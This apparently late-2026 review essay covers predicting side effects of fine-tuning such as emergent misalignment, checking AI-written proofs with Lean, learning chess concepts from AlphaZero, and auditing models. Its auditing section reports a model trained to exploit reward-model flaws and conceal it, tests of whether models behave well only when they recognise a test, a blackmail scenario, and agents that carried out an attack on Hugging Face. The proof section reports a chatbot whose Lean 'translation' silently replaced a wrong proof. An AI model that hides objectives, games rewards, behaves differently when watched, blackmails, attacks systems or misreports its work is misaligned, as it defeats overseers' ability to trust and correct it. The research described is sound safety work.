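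People are not yet good at predicting the unwanted side effects of training. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict a dataset's side effects. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 86 per cent for a frontier model.

Information from inside a model can help predict how training will change its behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activity that test questions produced before narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes another method of predicting unintended behaviour before training. In one test it predicted that the behaviour would appear in 23.2 per cent of answers, but after training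 the behaviour appeared in 63.4 per cent. The method underestimated the rate but still gave a useful warning, which searching the data for keywords had not.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers in one area, such as medicine, under many different settings. For each model they measured the share of unsafe answers in that area and in another, such as home repairs. The two shares roughly follow a formula:

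Φ⁻¹(share in the other area) = *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(share in the training area)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. If *α* is −1 and *β* is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to half the medical questions should also give them to 16 per cent of questions about home repairs. If the medical share rises to 84 per cent, the home-repair share should rise to 31 per cent.

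For each pair of areas, nearly the same line fitted all five models, which had between 7 and 14 billion weights. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four of the models and used it to predict the results for the fifth. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median score was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for excessive flattery. Among the exceptions was a pair of areas for which the slope *β* was only 0.16 in one model, but between 0.39 and 0.66 in the others.

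Builders can also use this pattern to limit side effects. Changing the learning rate or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the same line, so these changes reduced unsafe answers in the second area mainly by weakening what the model learned in the first. Training only certain layers changed the slope. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when the researchers updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. The choice of layers made little difference for flattery, and Mukherjee and colleagues can only suggest that flattery spreads more easily.

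The formula requires no knowledge of the mechanism, but someone has to fit a new line for each pair of areas by training models and measuring what they do. A builder can't use it to foresee problems in an area that nobody thought to measure.

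## What is understanding worth once a system has solved hard problems?

By late 2026, AI systems had answered many questions that people had failed to answer. Someone with such a system might want to check an answer, learn how the system found it, or predict what the system will do next. They can sometimes check an answer without knowing anything about the system, but a correct answer is little evidence of how the system will behave later.

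### Checking an answer

Mathematics has the best methods for checking a solution. A formal proof, written in a programming language such as Lean, breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a professor, a neural network or a random search produced the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that these cover 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given the model. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves roughly 216 that people have to check in some other way. (Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share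 with formal proofs at about a third.)

One of the formalised results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model's paper claims the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement of the theorem takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A mathematician who trusts Lean can therefore learn what the computer has verified by reading those nine lines. Someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the check.

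The results without a Lean proof are probably less reliable as a group, because nobody can formalise a flawed argument without repairing it first. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

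Expert readers miss mistakes too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking program that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review, though the main conclusions held after revision.

Human-written mathematics has this weakness too. When the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all apparently minor and correctable. The proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, no human had ever fully understood it. Mathematicians relied on it anyway, so trusting a result that nobody fully understands predates AI.

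### What a formal check leaves out

Lean verifies the statement it is given, which may not be the one people had in mind. Suppose someone tries to prove that a sorting program works by having Lean check that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. The statement also has to require that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming a match is easy for a nine-line statement about a standard function, but presumably much harder when the definitions alone fill many pages.

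The Lean proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a theorem from school algebra: *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The chatbot's Lean "translation" used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. The Lean proof was valid, but the written proof that the chatbot had been asked to translate was still wrong.

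Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI announced in September for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one step, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem uses five, so it proves something weaker than the paper claims. They say the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, though they don't say the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This matters little to readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but those who want to learn from the paper could spend months on an argument that nobody has verified.

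Lean also cannot show that a theorem is as important as its publisher claims. OpenAI described some later work as a rigorous existence proof for a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post by a critic of that work, argues that the construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it lacks a Higgs field, an essential part of that theory.

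Lean can check a claim only if someone has stated it exactly and its truth depends on nothing beyond the axioms. A claim that certain equations describe real particles fails the second condition, since only experiments can settle it. So does a claim that a new medicine is safe, and patient trials take years and may miss a rare side effect. Plans to reorganise hospitals, advice to governments and proposals for training the next AI system often fail both conditions, because people also disagree about what would count as success.

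Even in mathematics, nobody can formally check whether a theorem is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant. He found just one with formal verification.

### Learning from the answer

The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even finding a good approximate answer is infeasible. OpenAI's proof of it comes with a Lean certificate. Moshkovitz could not read the paper without help from an AI, which pieced together two of the main claims from statements scattered throughout the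 text. The proof depends on a strange recursive code unlike those specialists had used. She suspected a more natural proof exists, but thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from this one.

Others had the same trouble with less famous results. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that an October proof about a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplified his research. Weeks later he told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026). 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) adds that the proof had not yet been verified. Kim could use the result if it was correct, but the proof gave him no ideas for solving the next problem.

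Reading an answer closely can also turn up something more valuable than the answer. On 24 November, OpenAI published a paper on how fast computers can multiply matrices. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed a second result in the paper that the company had not announced. The proof implies that any circuit that checks whether a list of *n* items contains a duplicate needs at least about *n*(log *n*)^*a* logic gates, where *a* is a positive constant. Since the early 1970s, researchers had only been able to prove lower bounds proportional to *n* for comparable problems. In early December, other specialists still had to verify the claim. But checking the main theorem would not have shown that this intermediate step might be a breakthrough.

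In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looks for reusable ideas more systematically. He went through 38 of the 372 families of results and recorded the lemmas, constructions and inequalities that seemed new, along with the earlier work they resemble. He leaves their correctness and novelty for later study. Like Zamir and Williams, he studies what the model wrote, which may not show how it found the proof. Outsiders can do little else, because OpenAI has not released the model and only ten of the result families come with the prompts and an abridged summary of the model's reasoning.

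### Learning from inside the solver

Researchers with full access to a system can look directly for the concepts it has learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025).

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge: it has to help someone solve a task, and it should contain nothing irrelevant. Inside AlphaZero, they represent a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that picks out a direction in the network's activity. To find concepts that lie behind a plan, they used both the network and its search through future moves, and required the direction to distinguish the line of play that AlphaZero preferred from worse ones. Many directions may do this, so they chose the one that minimises

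‖*v*‖₁ = |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + |*v*₃| + …

Suppose [0, 3, 0] and [2, −2, 1] both satisfy the requirement. Their absolute values add up to 3 and 5, so the method picks the first, which leaves out irrelevant information by using only one nonzero number instead of three.

Most of what AlphaZero has learned is probably either familiar to good players or impossible to teach, so Schut and colleagues filtered its concepts for novelty and teachability. They tested novelty by comparing the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on human games, and kept concepts that contained information found only in AlphaZero's games. They tested teachability by teaching each concept to another AI agent that didn't have it, and kept the concept if the agent then did better on a related task.

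They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. The grandmasters first tried such puzzles by themselves, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Afterward, all four were better at finding the moves it would choose, and their comments suggested that they had followed its plans.

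A before-and-after comparison of four people can't show how much of the gain came from the new concepts and how much from practice with this kind of puzzle. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, which a player could reach through a different idea, just as two sorting networks gave the same answers by different methods. The technique finds only concepts that correspond to a straight direction in the network's activity, so it may have missed others. The researchers also taught by example, without putting each concept into words. This worked for players with decades of experience but might not work for beginners.

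Chess also made the task easier than medicine or politics would have. Schut and colleagues chose it partly because people can establish the truth about a chess position far more easily than the truth about a question at the frontier of a science. A grandmaster who learned a false lesson would soon discover the error by playing a strong engine, but a doctor who learned one from a diagnostic network might have to treat patients for years before noticing.

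### Judging what the system will do next

To judge what a system will do with access to a company's computers, a builder needs evidence about the system's dispositions, including any it has reason to hide. A verified proof produced by the system provides no such evidence.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere reported a blind test of whether people could find a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model, the one that recommended chocolate for soup, to exploit flaws in reward models and not to admit it. Four teams had three days to investigate it, knowing only that something about its training was concerning.

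The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing answers from the model.

The experiment shows that auditors with deep access can find a planted objective, but not how much internal analysis contributed, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data. The researchers had also implanted the objective with documents that described the flaws in reward models, so auditors who found those documents had much of the answer in plain English. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents. Internal analysis would then matter more, and its findings would be harder to confirm. Four teams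 is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access.

Anthropic now uses internal evidence in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers use this evidence partly to check whether the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. They suppress the internal patterns associated with that recognition and see whether its behaviour gets worse, much as they did in Sonnet 4.5's blackmail scenario. This is a good use of a partial tool because running more ordinary tests can't resolve that doubt. But it covers only the patterns researchers have found, and the results would look just as reassuring if the model recognised the test in some other way.

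Having records of an event doesn't guarantee an explanation either. The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could only tentatively explain why OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

### Whether understanding after success comes too late

Some people argue that builders should understand a system before it can solve hard problems, because afterwards it may be able to do irreversible damage and its owners will want to use it. Others argue that only capable systems contain the mechanisms worth studying. AlphaZero strongly supports this second view when the goal is to learn from the system. A grandmaster could have learned nothing from a network that played at a beginner's level, and nobody could have looked for Moshkovitz's strange code in a model too weak to develop it.

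A delay in understanding a theorem does little harm, because the theorem stays true while people work out why, and Kim can build on it in the meantime if someone has verified it. Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor at Imperial College London, insists that mathematicians need to know why a result is true as well as that it is true. A long delay threatens that aim, because proofs are being checked faster but people aren't reading them any faster. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By November, the company said, the same job took 30 hours. If a company released 372 families of results every three months and specialists fully understood 100 of them in that time, after a year there would be 4 × 272 = 1,088 that people could use but not explain.

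A system's future behaviour is different, because it may cause harm before anyone can explain it. But a builder can still examine a system after it has solved hard problems and before giving it customers, an internet connection or control of anything important. OpenAI's mathematics model, for example, solved hundreds of problems while it was still an internal model. This interval is useful only if the builder is careful, since a capable agent can cause harm during testing.

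A rough calculation shows how much such an examination could reduce expected harm. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous fault, which would cause 100 units of harm if the builder released the model. An audit finds half of such faults and raises no false alarms, and fixing a fault adds a loss of 5 units. Without the audit, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With it, the expected loss is 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.25. If the audit finishes only after the harm has occurred, the expected loss is still 10, however well the audit explains the fault. The benefit also disappears if the builder would release the model whatever the auditors found.

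Researchers can prepare much of an audit on weaker systems. In the hidden-objective experiment, the model's makers already knew its fault, so they could tell which teams were right. Researchers can develop tools and train auditors this way, but a stronger system may work differently, so someone still has to examine it once it exists.
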